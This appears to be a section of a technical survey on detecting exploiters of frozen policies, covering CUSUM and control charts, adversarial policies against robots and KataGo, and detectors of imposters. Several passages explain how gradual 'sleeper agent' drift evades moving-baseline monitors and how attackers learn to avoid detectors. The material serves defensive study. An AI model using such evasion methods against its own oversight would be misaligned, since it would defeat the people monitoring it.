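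One remedy is a stricter limit of 3.9 standard errors, at which a check of 1,000 innocent players produces a false alarm about one time in twenty. A paper player then needs about 160 games, instead of 96, to have an even chance of being flagged, which seems acceptable. Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) describes tests that do this for many streams of data arriving over time and also limit the share of cleared streams that should have raised an alarm.

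In *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, Chen and Li (2019) aim instead to keep normal streams running as long as possible while limiting the share of changed streams among those still active. They switch off each stream permanently once they detect a change in it. A designer using this method would tolerate a small, known proportion of exploiters to exclude fewer innocent players. The method is Bayesian, so the designer has to supply a prior estimate of when changes are likely to happen.

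Checking individual records has limits too. If most players leave after 30 games, almost no record is long enough to judge on its own, so the designer has to pool records. Joint exploits are also hard to detect from individual records. When four power plant owners schedule their outages for the same week, each outage looks ordinary, and only the shared timing is unusual.

### Adding up the evidence

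Waiting for a full batch of games wastes time when a player's results are already lopsided. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a plan that collects cases only until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two. The investigator sets the risk of each kind of error beforehand. Wald's sequential probability ratio test measures the evidence by comparing how likely each result is under two hypotheses.

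A random player wins a third of games against the program and a paper player wins half. A paper player is therefore 1.5 times as likely as a random player to win a game, and 0.75 times as likely to draw or lose. The designer adds up the logarithms of these ratios, so each win adds 0.41 to a running total and every other result subtracts 0.29. If the designer accepts a 0.1% risk of accusing a random player and a 5% risk of clearing a paper player, they accuse the player when the total reaches about 6.9 and clear the player when it falls to about −3. A decision takes about 110 games on average for a paper player and 55 for a random one. A test of fixed length with the same risks would need about 190.

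The test assumes that a player is one type or the other from start to finish. Someone who plays at random for 500 games and then discovers paper has almost certainly passed already. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles this case by never clearing anyone. Whenever the total would fall below zero, it restarts from zero:

$$C_t=\max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1}+\log f_1(x_t)-\log f_0(x_t)\bigr)$$

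Here $C_t$ is the running total after game $t$, $x_t$ is the result of that game, $f_0$ gives its probability under normal behaviour and $f_1$ its probability after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a threshold $b$. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that if $b=\log\gamma$, a false alarm takes at least $\gamma$ observations on average. To allow at most one per 100,000 games, the designer sets $b$ at 11.5. A paper player's total rises by about 0.059 a game, so it reaches the threshold in a little under 200 games. With 1,000 innocent players each playing 100 games a week, this setting still allows up to one false alarm a week.

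CUSUM's gain over a Shewhart chart depends on the size of the change. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) works out a case where the mean moves by about 6.2 standard deviations. The Shewhart chart nearly always catches that change at the first observation, so adding up past results, as CUSUM does, would gain nothing. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in the data, which CUSUM caught after 60 observations. Halving the threshold would have caught it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm long before the change. The paper player's advantage is about 0.3 standard deviations a game, so it is one of the small shifts.

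A designer has to tune CUSUM to a particular size of change. For normally distributed measurements, CUSUM subtracts an allowance from each deviation before adding it to the total. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best allowance as half the shift the designer wants to detect. An advantage smaller than the allowance tends not to build up.

The charts so far treat each extra day of delay as equally bad, which is wrong for a cascade. Halme and Koivunen describe a variant for damage that grows exponentially, by a factor $\beta$ at each step. The variant adds $\log\beta$ to the running total at each step, so the total climbs faster after a change. For the same rate of false alarms, this variant has the smallest worst-case average penalty.

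If the observations are independent and the designer knows both $f_0$ and $f_1$, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for a given rate of false alarms. In practice the designer has to guess $f_1$, because a designer who knew exactly what an exploiter's results look like would already have found the exploit and could probably fix it. Independence is also doubtful, since people's behaviour depends on their own past and on their friends, as Xie and colleagues note of social networks. The hardest assumption to meet is that $f_0$ stays the same.

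### When normal behaviour moves

In rock-paper-scissors, the designer can get the baseline from the rules, because a random player averages zero however long the program has been running. Few deployed systems have such a fixed baseline, because customers' habits change and agents get better at their work for legitimate reasons. The designer then has to estimate normal behaviour from past behaviour and decide how far back to look.

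Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this choice in simulated populations of AI agents. At each step they put the same questions to every agent. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers get similar numbers. They average the embeddings of an agent's repeated answers to each question to get a profile of that agent at that step. They then compute the distance between every pair of profiles, across agents and steps, and place each profile as a point on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible. They repeat this mapping for the population as a whole, measuring the distance between two steps by comparing all the agents' points at one with all their points at the other. In the experiments this gives one number per step, which they track on a Shewhart chart.

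The main simulation has five agents and 50 questions. Forty questions have permanent answers, and ten have answers that change occasionally, like one about the weather. Each agent starts with a fifth of the answers and has to ask the others for the rest. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, so a healthy population in this simulation has to keep changing.

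Helm and colleagues set the limits of a fixed baseline using data from steps 100 to 300. The population then drifted below the lower limit, setting off repeated false alarms. A moving baseline, which recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, raised few alarms.

They then added a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally up to step 400 and then increasingly gives a false answer that the other agents store and repeat. When its behaviour changed suddenly, the moving baseline produced several alarms in a row, but when the change was gradual, the limits moved with the population and the charted values mostly stayed within them.

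To test how reliable this was, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications each with no attacker, a fast attacker and a slow one, and set alarm limits at 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slow attacker set off fewer alarms than the fast one at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations it was barely distinguishable on the chart from no attacker. A limit of 2 is more sensitive, but with normal noise it would also raise a false alarm at about one step in twenty. These runs used a simple rule instead of the language model because of the cost, and the two behaved similarly in a comparison. A more serious limitation is that the map uses data from the whole run, including steps later than the one under test. A live monitor would not have that later data, so it would need a reference period to fix the map, and an attacker active during that period could distort the map.

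The paper player illustrates why the moving baseline fails. Suppose the designer compares each batch of 96 games with the player's previous ten batches. In the first batch after the player discovers paper, the expected total is 24 points against a baseline of zero. Five batches later, half of the baseline comes from paper games, so it has risen to 12 and the gap has halved. After ten batches the baseline is 24 and the gap is gone, though the player is still winning just as much. Helm and colleagues prove that, in general, if a lasting shift changes only the average, the chance of an alarm is exactly the ordinary false-alarm rate once the window has passed, so the designer has only the length of one window to notice the shift.

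A change that arrives slowly enough never produces a large gap in any one window, but the small gaps add up. This is the basis of their main theorem. For any moving baseline of this kind, there is some pattern of gradual defection that displaces the population's summary by a chosen amount, up to a ceiling that depends on the system, while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as desired to the false-alarm rate. The theorem needs several assumptions:

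- Without an attack, the tracked number varies independently from step to step around a constant mean, and extreme values are very rare.
- The displacement grows in proportion to the expected number of false answers, within a limited total.
- With more attackers the displacement becomes more predictable, and there are enough of them to make it reliable.
- When false answers are rare, each step changes the tracked number only slightly.

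Helm and colleagues admit that the assumption about ordinary variation fails in their own simulation, because the population drifts by itself, though they expect the result to extend to milder forms of dependence. They state the other conditions without deriving them from how agents behave. The theorem also shows only that such a pattern exists, and real agents might be unable to find it.

Their larger simulations give it some support. In one with 100,000 agents, attackers making up 0.1% of the population got the false answer into the memories of 57% of the others, with no more alarms than in matching runs without attackers. In runs with fewer questions, a single attacker reached every other agent, but in populations of 1,000 or more the rate of alarms rose by 40% to 80%, which a careful observer could have noticed.

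Switching to CUSUM doesn't solve the problem. A CUSUM with a moving baseline absorbs the shift in the same way, and one with a fixed baseline adds up the changes from ordinary learning until they raise an alarm. Helm and colleagues suggest running a moving CUSUM alongside a moving Shewhart chart, since one may detect a pattern that the other misses.

They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every adversary. This would be a much stronger result than the theorem. It seems unlikely to hold for a monitor that can check answers against the truth, because in their simulation the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and stayed down under the gradual attack, while ordinary learning kept accuracy up. If the conjecture is right, it probably applies only to monitors that can observe only behaviour.

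Slow drift can happen even when no attacker is trying to hide. If the paper trick spreads by word of mouth over a year, the program's average loss rises gradually, and a moving baseline rises with it. A designer can guard against this by also keeping a chart with a fixed baseline and treating its alarms as reasons to investigate. The fixed chart will show that behaviour is now far from where it started, but not whether the change is harmful.

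### What an alarm can mean

An alarm from any of these charts means only that behaviour has probably changed. The world may have changed, the agents may have improved, or they may be exploiting the policy. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) points out that most definitions of drift refer to the joint distribution of features and outcomes, without distinguishing which part of the process behind the data has changed. In the paper's simulated data, changes with different causes left different patterns, so a designer may sometimes be able to tell them apart. But two causes can look identical in the quantity the designer charts.

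Consider again the lender that approves applicants with a low card balance on statement day. One month the share of applicants with low balances jumps. Perhaps employers paid their yearly bonuses. Perhaps people have paid off their debts to qualify, or perhaps they are borrowing from friends for a day. The chart looks the same in all three cases, but other evidence differs:

| Further evidence | The world changed | Applicants improved | Applicants are gaming |
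|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule in randomly chosen branches only | Balances fall equally in all branches | Balances fall more where the rule applies | Balances fall more where the rule applies |
| Follow each person's balance through the month | Most people's balances fall at about the same time | Balances stay low all month | Balances are low only around statement day |
| Check who repays | Repayment may rise, fall or stay the same | Newly approved applicants repay about as well as earlier ones | Newly approved applicants default more often |

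Controlled variation of the policy is the best way to rule out an outside cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, turn it into an automatic test. They temporarily replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern that depends on a feature of each case, and swap the pattern at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more or less common depending on which prediction they receive, the predictions are causing the change. In simulated data the method worked better with longer intervals and tended to miss weak effects with short ones. Across all their experiments it wrongly reported an effect in 0% to 20% of runs. They consider this low, but 20% is much higher than the 1% at which they had set the statistical test.

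Such a test also subjects some people to arbitrary decisions while it runs, and it works only if agents know which rule they face. If applicants in every branch believe that the old rule still applies, balances will fall everywhere and the lender will wrongly conclude that outside conditions caused the fall.

A policy is easier to vary in a game. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors program switches its favourite move from rock to scissors against a random half of its opponents. Against them, paper now loses an average of 0.25 a game and rock wins 0.25. A player who just likes paper will probably keep playing it and lose, while a player who has been studying the program will soon move to rock. Their winnings before the switch could not distinguish them, because both were up by the same amount.

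The lender can't tell improvement from gaming by varying the policy, because both are responses to it. It needs individual records or outcomes. The balance on other days of the month is easy to check, but it exposes only the trick the lender has thought of. Repayment is harder to fake, since it is the quality the rule was meant to reward. But it may take a year or more to observe, and a lender normally sees it only for people it approved. To find out whether it is turning away good borrowers, the lender would have to approve a few applicants at random and wait to see whether they repay.

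## Game experiments: opponents trained against a frozen policy

An agent facing a frozen policy has an ordinary learning problem, but the theory doesn't predict how much the agent will win or how long it will take to learn. Researchers have measured both in games, where the rules determine who wins and the same two players can meet thousands of times. They freeze a strong policy and train an opponent solely to beat it. They call the opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the frozen policy its victim.

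### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that control simulated robots in four two-player games. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The others are a football penalty shoot-out and two kinds of sumo wrestling, one between human-shaped robots and one between four-legged ones. The victims had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, completing 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. It could observe the victim's actions without limit but had no access to the weights of the victim's network.

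A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The best of five adversaries won 86%. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponent. The adversary also did badly in the version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the victim observes fewer joint positions there (15 compared with 24), which leaves the adversary less to manipulate. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

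The adversary in the running game might have won by physically blocking the runner, or because seeing the adversary disrupted the runner's control. To test which, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its reading of the adversary's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
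| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% at most |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but against the adversary it turned a likely loss into an almost certain win. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, a runner that couldn't see it should have done no better, so it must have been winning through what the runner observed. It couldn't tamper with the runner's sensors, so it could influence those observations only by moving its own body. The test doesn't identify which feature of the posture matters, and masking is no use as a repair because a masked runner loses most of its games to a normal blocker.

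Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect, using one that moved at random and another that never moved. Each won less than 1% of games at running and sumo, though they won as many as 30% to 50% in the penalty shoot-out. So in most of the games, the victims coped with unfamiliar behaviour and failed only against an opponent trained against them.

### The victim's activations as a warning

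A neural network turns observations into actions by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 of a victim's activations at each step while it played a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations, then used it to measure how likely the victim's activations were when it played other opponents. The activations were least likely against the adversary, and they also varied more from step to step than against a normal opponent.

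Unlikely activations are a possible warning signal because a designer can inspect its own policy even when it knows nothing about the opponent. They can also be measured during a game, whereas a win-loss record requires finished games. But the activations under the random opponent were only slightly more likely than under the adversary, and the random opponent hardly ever won at running or sumo. In sumo between human-shaped players, even normal opponents that the model hadn't seen before looked as unusual as the random one. A monitor that flagged unlikely activations would therefore flag many harmless new opponents. Gleave and colleagues didn't turn the signal into a detector, so they give no false-alarm rate.

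The researchers tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced this loss, and a normal blocker then won 57% of games. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had before the repair. They tripped the runner physically instead of confusing it, which suggests that the repair had removed one weakness and left another.

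### A superhuman Go program

These robots played worse than people would, so a more capable program might not have had their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. This search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

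Their adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength and learned little. They first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a set level. After that, they increased KataGo's search. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This requires more access than Gleave and colleagues had allowed, but anyone who downloads KataGo has it.

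The first exploit Wang and colleagues found led KataGo to end the game too early by passing. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the exploit with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

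They repeated the attack on this repaired version and got a very different adversary. It encourages KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo fails to recognise that it is in danger. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or six years on a single graphics processor (GPU). Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Deeper search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour for each move. Those two figures come from 50 games each and could be off by more than ten percentage points.

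The first of these results gives a rough lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes black half the time, the equilibrium value is 0. The adversary averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 a game, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95. A program that always resigned would have an exploitability of 1.

Human amateurs beat the adversary because it learned how to defeat KataGo and little else about Go. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Those professionals weren't looking for an exploit, so their years of use were poor evidence that there was none.

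KataGo's win estimates gave no useful warning either. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Its activations were more informative. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. In one late layer of the network, a few groups of activations differed sharply between the two positions, and later training on ring positions changed the same groups. A designer could perhaps watch for this pattern, but only after learning about the exploit, whereas the general test for unusual activations doesn't require that knowledge.

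### From one program to others, and to people

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong unless they share KataGo's weakness.

People could exploit that weakness much more reliably. One of the team, a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so its users can't examine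 its network as Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's.

The effort needed to discover an exploit is therefore a poor predictor of how many agents will be able to use it. Discovering this one took years of GPU time and unrestricted access to the victim, but a skilled person needed only some game records to copy it. The trained adversary is itself easy to beat, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper, but a person can use the exploit against programs and play normally against everyone else.

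### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo had been training on these positions for only about five months by then, so the repair may have needed more time.

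Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo networks with over twice as much of this training, along with two other repairs. The figures below show the share of games the adversaries won.

| Repair | Old adversary | New or retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits |
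| A different network architecture | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Retraining the adversary against the December 2023 network took only 8% as much computing as the defence, and the new attack was a slight variation on the old one. KataGo did better with more search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a retrained adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary using it won 91% of games at 512 visits, but also did worse against deeper search. After KataGo's developer added examples of both exploits to the training, Tseng and colleagues trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

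For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues went back to the original KataGo and alternated between training it and training the adversary, for nine rounds. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the current adversary, with 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was practising on in each round, but the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter as much computing as the victim.

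The 81% in the table comes from a separate adversary, which had never played the versions from earlier rounds. It used less than 5% as much computing as the victim, though this was still about 1,400 GPU-days, or nearly four years on a single GPU. It won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits. Searching that much would give a designer real protection against this particular adversary, but a system that has to answer quickly would get very little.

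The third repair changed the network's design. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked were convolutional, which means they build up a view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method would fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players, but it also lost to ring attacks. Even the old adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat it occasionally.

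Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself sees few positions that its own style doesn't produce. Rings are rare in such games, and they vary in size and in the stones inside and around them. A human player can learn the general idea from a few examples, but the networks seem to learn only the particular kinds of ring they have practised on.

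All the repairs made successful attacks harder, and each stopped or nearly stopped the adversary it was aimed at, except the new architecture, which wasn't aimed at any one adversary. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. But the designer has to find the possible attacks in advance, because an attacker needs only one that the designer missed.

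### KataGo since 2024

These results describe older versions of KataGo. Its public training project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but it rates them by playing KataGo networks against one another. Such ratings would not reveal an exploit that no KataGo network uses, so the gain in strength is little evidence of whether the weakness remains.

By August 2026 KataGo had also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a vendor's notice about its own Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misread positions in complicated fights. It doesn't mention adversaries. The failure of the earlier transformer gives some reason to expect that the new networks are vulnerable too, but it isn't conclusive because that transformer was weaker and had learned only from games against itself.

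Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The weakness has probably survived in some form, but there appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against the 2026 networks, so how often one would win is unknown.

### Looking for exploits before release

Designers can run the same attack on their own policy before anyone else does. Each adversary they train gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability and an opponent to train the policy against. The experiments with KataGo suggest that one adversary is not enough, because a policy repaired against it may still lose to the next adversary trained.

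Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, builds a varied set of opponents. It keeps a pool of policies for each player and finds the equilibrium of the game in which players may use only those policies. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds the response to the pool, and repeats. Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response earns more than zero against that mix, so the search stops.

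In Go, the method can't calculate the best response, so it has to train one. It may therefore stop because the training failed rather than because the policy is safe. It may also need a very large pool.

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II using a league of players with different roles. The main agents learned to beat all the other players. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, so they could succeed with a single narrow trick, as the KataGo adversary does. Other exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of past players stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep practising against old exploits. The nine rounds of attack and defence with KataGo resemble a league with one exploiter at a time, and nearly all the adversaries in that experiment found variations of the same exploit.

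Wang and colleagues suggest that both methods may produce more robust policies than ordinary self-play but require more computation. Like Tseng and colleagues, they leave this to future work, so the Go experiments provide no evidence that a league would have removed the ring weakness.

Designers can also search for situations that a policy handles badly without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does this with quality-diversity search. The search keeps the most damaging example of each of many kinds of situation, rather than only the worst one overall. This could help with the lack of variety among the KataGo adversaries, and it is faster because no opponent has to be trained. But a situation that a policy handles badly is an exploit only if an opponent can bring it about. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to other research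 that got KataGo to play badly by adding two moves to a game, because KataGo would have had to choose one of those moves itself.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) uses AI coding agents to write and revise programs for both attack and defence. The victims are a simulated car driving 60 metres along a clear road and a simulated humanoid walking three metres. In each of eight rounds, five attackers faced one shared defender. Some attacks kept breaking the defence, and by the fifth and sixth rounds the attackers were targeting the new defence itself, so a repair can give attackers something new to exploit.

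In the humanoid trials, the researchers also ran each attack without any defence, and didn't score the attacks that failed to disrupt the robot. Otherwise, the defender would have received credit for stopping attacks that didn't work anyway. But each robot had only one eight-round run, so another run might have gone quite differently.

### From a single opponent to a deployed policy

Most of these adversaries had unlimited attempts. An agent that could try one action a minute against a live service would need 38 years to match the 20 million steps of the robot adversaries. A thousand accounts working together would need two weeks, but their activity would be easier to notice. Query limits could therefore slow discovery considerably when the policy exists only on the designer's servers. They would do little once someone has learned the exploit elsewhere, as the players who beat FineArt had.

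The adversaries also trained alone, against one victim at a time. A deployed policy faces many agents, which may copy an exploit, compete over it or learn to beat others that use it. A 97% win rate in one pairing can't be used to estimate what share of a population would find the exploit or how quickly the designer's total losses would grow.

The robot contests and Go are also zero-sum, but outside games the person manipulating a policy may be a third party who isn't competing with it. Gleave and colleagues mention that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a driverless car's camera records, and a trader can place orders that appear in a trading program's data. The reduction to a single-agent problem works even when the agent's reward isn't the victim's loss, so a third party can learn to influence a frozen policy in the same way as an opponent.

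Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever someone stands close to the kerb. A rival company could pay people to stand there and gain from the customers who give up on late deliveries. The robot's designer would see only more pedestrians and slower journeys. A chart of what each agent gains from the robot would show nothing unusual, because the people at the kerb gain nothing from the robot and the rival never interacts with it.

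The masked runner experiment gives this possibility some support, since the adversary did its damage without contact. But that adversary was the only other body the runner could observe, and a bystander in a busy street would probably have less influence. In Yao and colleagues' attack on a group of learners, the attacker is also an outsider, but the victims keep learning, and the attacker directly falsifies what one of them observes. Neither experiment tests a third party who can only act in plain view of a frozen policy, which is the position of most people who deal with a deployed system.

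## Experiments with detectors of exploiters and cascades

The robot experiments showed that a victim's activations look unusual when it plays against an adversary, but the researchers didn't build a detector from that signal. Other researchers have built detectors and measured how often the detectors catch an exploiter, how often they flag an innocent agent and how long they take. Most of these tests use a known attacker so that the researchers can check the detector's results. Only some tests let the attacker learn to avoid the detector, and detectors usually do worse in those tests.

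### Comparing teammates' actions with predictions

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) studies teams of agents that share a reward. An attacker takes control of one member and uses it to make the team fail. With no central monitor, the other members must each detect the attack from their own observations.

The researchers first train the team and freeze its policies. Each agent then learns to predict a teammate's next action from its own observations, over 20,000 episodes of normal play. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. When the team is deployed, each agent compares the action its teammate takes with the action it considered most likely:

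$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the teammate actually takes. If the predictor gives a 60% chance of advancing, 30% of waiting and 10% of retreating, then advancing scores 0, waiting scores −0.69 and retreating scores −1.79. The agent averages the scores over the episode so far, or over a recent window, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. When the predictor gives all actions about the same probability, they all score close to 0, so unpredictability alone doesn't raise an alarm.

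Kazari and colleagues tested this in two StarCraft II battles with teams of five and ten, a chase with three hunters, and a game in which five agents collect food on a grid. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Against an attacker that picked the most damaging actions, the AUC was between 0.98 and 1. Against one that fed the victim false observations, it ranged from 0.87 in the food game to 0.999 in StarCraft. In the ten-agent battle, which could last up to 150 steps, the team caught both attacks in under ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took relatively longer in the chase, where agents have only five actions and choose among them almost evenly at the start.

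Neither of those attackers accounted for the detector. The researchers then trained attackers that knew the detector's predictions and thresholds, rewarding them for harming the team and penalizing them for improbable actions. In three of the four games, the attackers that were hard to detect also did less harm, because they had to behave much like the agent they had replaced. In the food game, one attacker did as much harm as an attacker that ignored the detector, and the team caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common, or that the task needs such close coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

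The false-alarm rates also come from an easy case, in which each agent watched only the one teammate that the attacker might control. If everyone in a team of ten watched everyone else, the team would need 90 predictors instead of nine and would raise more false alarms at the same thresholds. More seriously, the method assumes that innocent teammates never change their behavior. A teammate that found a better route to the food would look just as suspicious as an attacker. The method suits a fleet of robots whose policies the designer has frozen much better than customers or traders who are still learning.

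### Asking a group to watch itself

When the agents are language models, a designer can tell them to look out for imposters. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, tested this on groups that play chess. Four agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose each move together. A chess engine offers them four moves of different quality without revealing which is best. Each agent analyses one move, reads the other analyses, recommends a move and votes. An imposter gives a false analysis and argues for a weak move.

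The engine also scores the final position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a positive score means the group is ahead. The researchers played 20 games in each setting, using the same 20 openings, and report the median. An agent playing alone scored 0.

| Defence | No imposter | Strongest imposters |
|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warn the agents that one of them may be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
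| Show the agents an outside detector's suspicions | +93 | +30.5 |
| Let the outside detector expel suspects silently | no result | +262 |

With no imposter present, the warning alone lowered the group's score by about one and a half pawns. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest player lowered it less, leaving the group at +91. The warned agents accused one another, and some concluded that they must be the imposter themselves. They also wrote 57% more reasoning text. When a weak honest player was present, they tended to blame it.

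The warning did help when there was an imposter, so its value depends on how common imposters are. If we treat the medians as averages, the warning lowers an honest group's score by 151.5 centipawns and raises the score of a group with one of the strongest imposters by 429.5. It is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 26% of games have an imposter. Against the weaker imposters from early in the study, an unwarned group scored −116 and a warned one +72, which raises the threshold to about 45%. Few designers face a population with that many imposters. These results come from agents told to be suspicious, and agents that report one another unprompted may behave differently.

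Showing the agents an outside detector's results also caused problems. In honest groups, the detector nearly always gave each agent a zero probability of being dishonest, which was correct. But many agents took this as a sign that their teammates were competent or that the majority was right. Agents that had defended the best move against the majority gave in 31% of the time without the detector's report and 85% of the time with it.

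The outside detector is a small language model with three billion parameters. For each agent, it takes the four analyses and that agent's recommendation, and outputs the probability that the agent is an imposter. In the most successful setting, any agent with a probability above 50% was expelled for the rest of the game, and the other agents weren't told why. The detector flagged imposters on only 34% of their turns, but one flag was enough to expel an agent. It removed the imposter in 89% of games and expelled only one honest agent across all 20 games. Removal took seven moves on average. If every turn had carried an independent 34% chance of a flag, removal would have taken about three moves, so some imposters were probably much harder to catch than others.

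The comparison in the table is somewhat biased toward expulsion, because in that setting the same agent was the imposter all game, so removing it solved the problem. In the other settings, a different agent could be the imposter on each turn. The researchers also didn't test silent expulsion in a group with no imposter. The low probabilities in honest groups suggest that it would do little harm there, but 20 games with one model and one task are limited evidence.

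The detector also needs updating as imposters change. Le Mercier and colleagues used an evolutionary search to produce 240 imposter strategies, selecting strategies that did damage and evaded detectors trained on earlier ones. They measured detection by F1, which is high only if the detector catches most imposters and most of its flags are correct. A simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words scored 0.99 on the first 178 strategies and 0.02 on the next 62. The language-model detector, trained only on the first group, scored 0.616 on the second.

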